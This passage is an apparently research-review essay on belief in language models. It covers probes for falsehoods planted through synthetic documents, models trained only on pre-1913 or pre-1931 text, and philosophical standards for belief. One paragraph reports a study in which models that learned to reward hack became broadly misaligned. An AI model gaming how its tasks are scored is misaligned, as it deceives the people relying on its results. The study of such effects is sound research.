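The researchers therefore designed a stricter test. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts that they hadn't planted. They then trained probes on statements about 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. They included true planted facts so that the probes couldn't succeed just by recognising anything that came from synthetic documents. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the events after the end of the training text and three of the five shortly before it.

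The later events are weak evidence that planting works, because the model had no information that contradicted the false versions and often found them plausible to begin with. The earlier events are better evidence, but there are only three of them. If a probe detects a falsehood, that doesn't show that the model rejects it. Slocum and colleagues note that the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and that the probes may have responded to those words.

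### Models whose text ends in 1913 or 1930

A fine-tuned model still contains much of what it learned earlier. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to ignore events after a certain date doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of them. Researchers can avoid both problems by training a model from scratch on old text. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens of training text and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931.

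Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, with 7 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. To test whether such models keep to their cutoffs, they used 2,344 historical events and measured how improbable each model found the description and year of an event:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description and year})}{\text{length in bytes}}.$$

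The researchers measured surprise in bits per byte, so a 100-byte description with a probability of $2^{-120}$ would score 1.2. For the models trained on old text, surprise began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while for a modern Llama model it remained flat. The researchers also asked the models to explain the events and date them. They counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and added information that wasn't in the question.

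| Model | Cutoff | Correct, events before the cutoff | Correct, events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 1930 | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| talkie, trained to follow instructions | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, base model | 1913 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, trained to follow instructions | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Most of talkie's improvement probably comes from elicitation, because the instruction examples came from old reference works such as etiquette manuals, which are unlikely to have taught it hundreds of historical dates. Its low scores on events after the cutoff are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem, since a model that recalls few events from any period would show little later knowledge even if it had some. Later knowledge did get into TypewriterLM, which had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of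 1964, because library catalogues sometimes date a whole series of volumes by the year it began.

The makers of such models differ in how they describe what the models represent. SourceForge's *History LLMs*, a copy of the Ranke-4B project's description, calls them "aggregate witnesses" to the textual culture of their time. In Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, the Ranke-4B team lists "reconstructing historical belief spaces" among its aims. Luo and colleagues say only that TypewriterLM reflects "one possible 1913 worldview".

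The claim about textual culture is the easiest to defend. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's libraries, so very little of it is by people who never published a book. Most of the text dates from the nineteenth century, so much of it was already decades old in 1913. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian reports that talkie wrote verse in the style of different periods depending on how the prompt was worded. Such a model may therefore hold several overlapping pictures of the past rather than the outlook of a single year.

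The place and language of the text matter too. *Wieszcz-XIX* covers models trained on Polish writing from before 1918, when Poland was not independent. Such a model and TypewriterLM might give different answers about Poland even if each represented its training text perfectly.

Test scores also depend on how the question is worded. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday common-sense questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40%, while a modern Qwen model's fell from 66 to 54%. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* comes with a modern model of the same design and amount of training computation, which allows cleaner comparisons. Researchers could fit probes for places and dates to both models. Borders and capitals that changed after 1930 would be more informative than coastlines, which should look nearly the same in both.

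### Whether a belief has to be accurate

Philosophers disagree about how much truth a system needs before we can say that it has beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation a belief:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about subjects on which the model should have the facts.
- *Coherence*: it fits together logically and doesn't change when someone rephrases a statement.
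- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to choose its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy among their criteria for belief because they want beliefs to help explain why language models perform so well. If a model represents truth badly but its performance doesn't suffer, something else must explain the performance. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, but found this much harder to test. They also argue that true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, lead to success.

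One can reply that a thoroughly false representation is still a representation if it is coherent and the model uses it. The philosopher David Lewis held that an interpreter should attribute to people the errors we would have made with their evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that someone who controls a model's training text could deceive it as completely as Descartes's demon, and that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on synthetic text. They therefore disagree with the reply mostly about which standard is useful in practice.

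The planted cake temperature is compatible with both views, because the accuracy standard applies to a broad set of ordinary facts and a model can meet it while being wrong about cakes. Slocum and colleagues also followed the order that Herrmann and Levinstein recommend, starting with facts the model had right and then moving to falsehoods. Their probe was trained on general knowledge and also worked on planted facts, which is some evidence of uniformity. The effect on the oven code and the budget estimates suggests use, though nobody edited the activations to confirm it.

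When planted facts fell short, the problem was usually coherence or use. The model that applied the false law of gravity and also rejected it was incoherent. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a failure closer to use. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable, and the models then spoke of it favourably. But when later training taught the models to reward hack, they still became broadly misaligned. Presenting reward hacking in a different way during that later training prevented the misalignment. Jose and Stastny found that such documents could predictably steer what models learned from later training when they added a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an existing one, such as the link between reward hacking and misalignment. The reward-hacking documents concerned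 a judgement about conduct rather than a fact, so factual beliefs might behave differently.

None of these experiments gave a large model an entirely false picture of the world, but a variation on Park's experiment shows what that would involve. Suppose someone shuffled the labels of the 5,075 cities before training, so that, for example, the label for Paris went with the position of Lima. As long as the labels themselves carry no information about location, the network would learn just as well. Its internal map would be as coherent as before, and it would use the map in the same way, but nearly every answer would be false of the cities that the labels originally named.

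This supports the reply, since the inside of the network would be just as much like a map. It also shows why an interpreter needs the model to be accurate about some things. Someone who didn't know about the shuffle would naturally conclude that the network had an accurate map with different names for the cities. They would have to establish which city each label stands for before they could say that the map is false. In the cake experiment, the model's many correct statements about ovens, flour and baking show that "cake" means cake, so we can say that the model has the temperature wrong.
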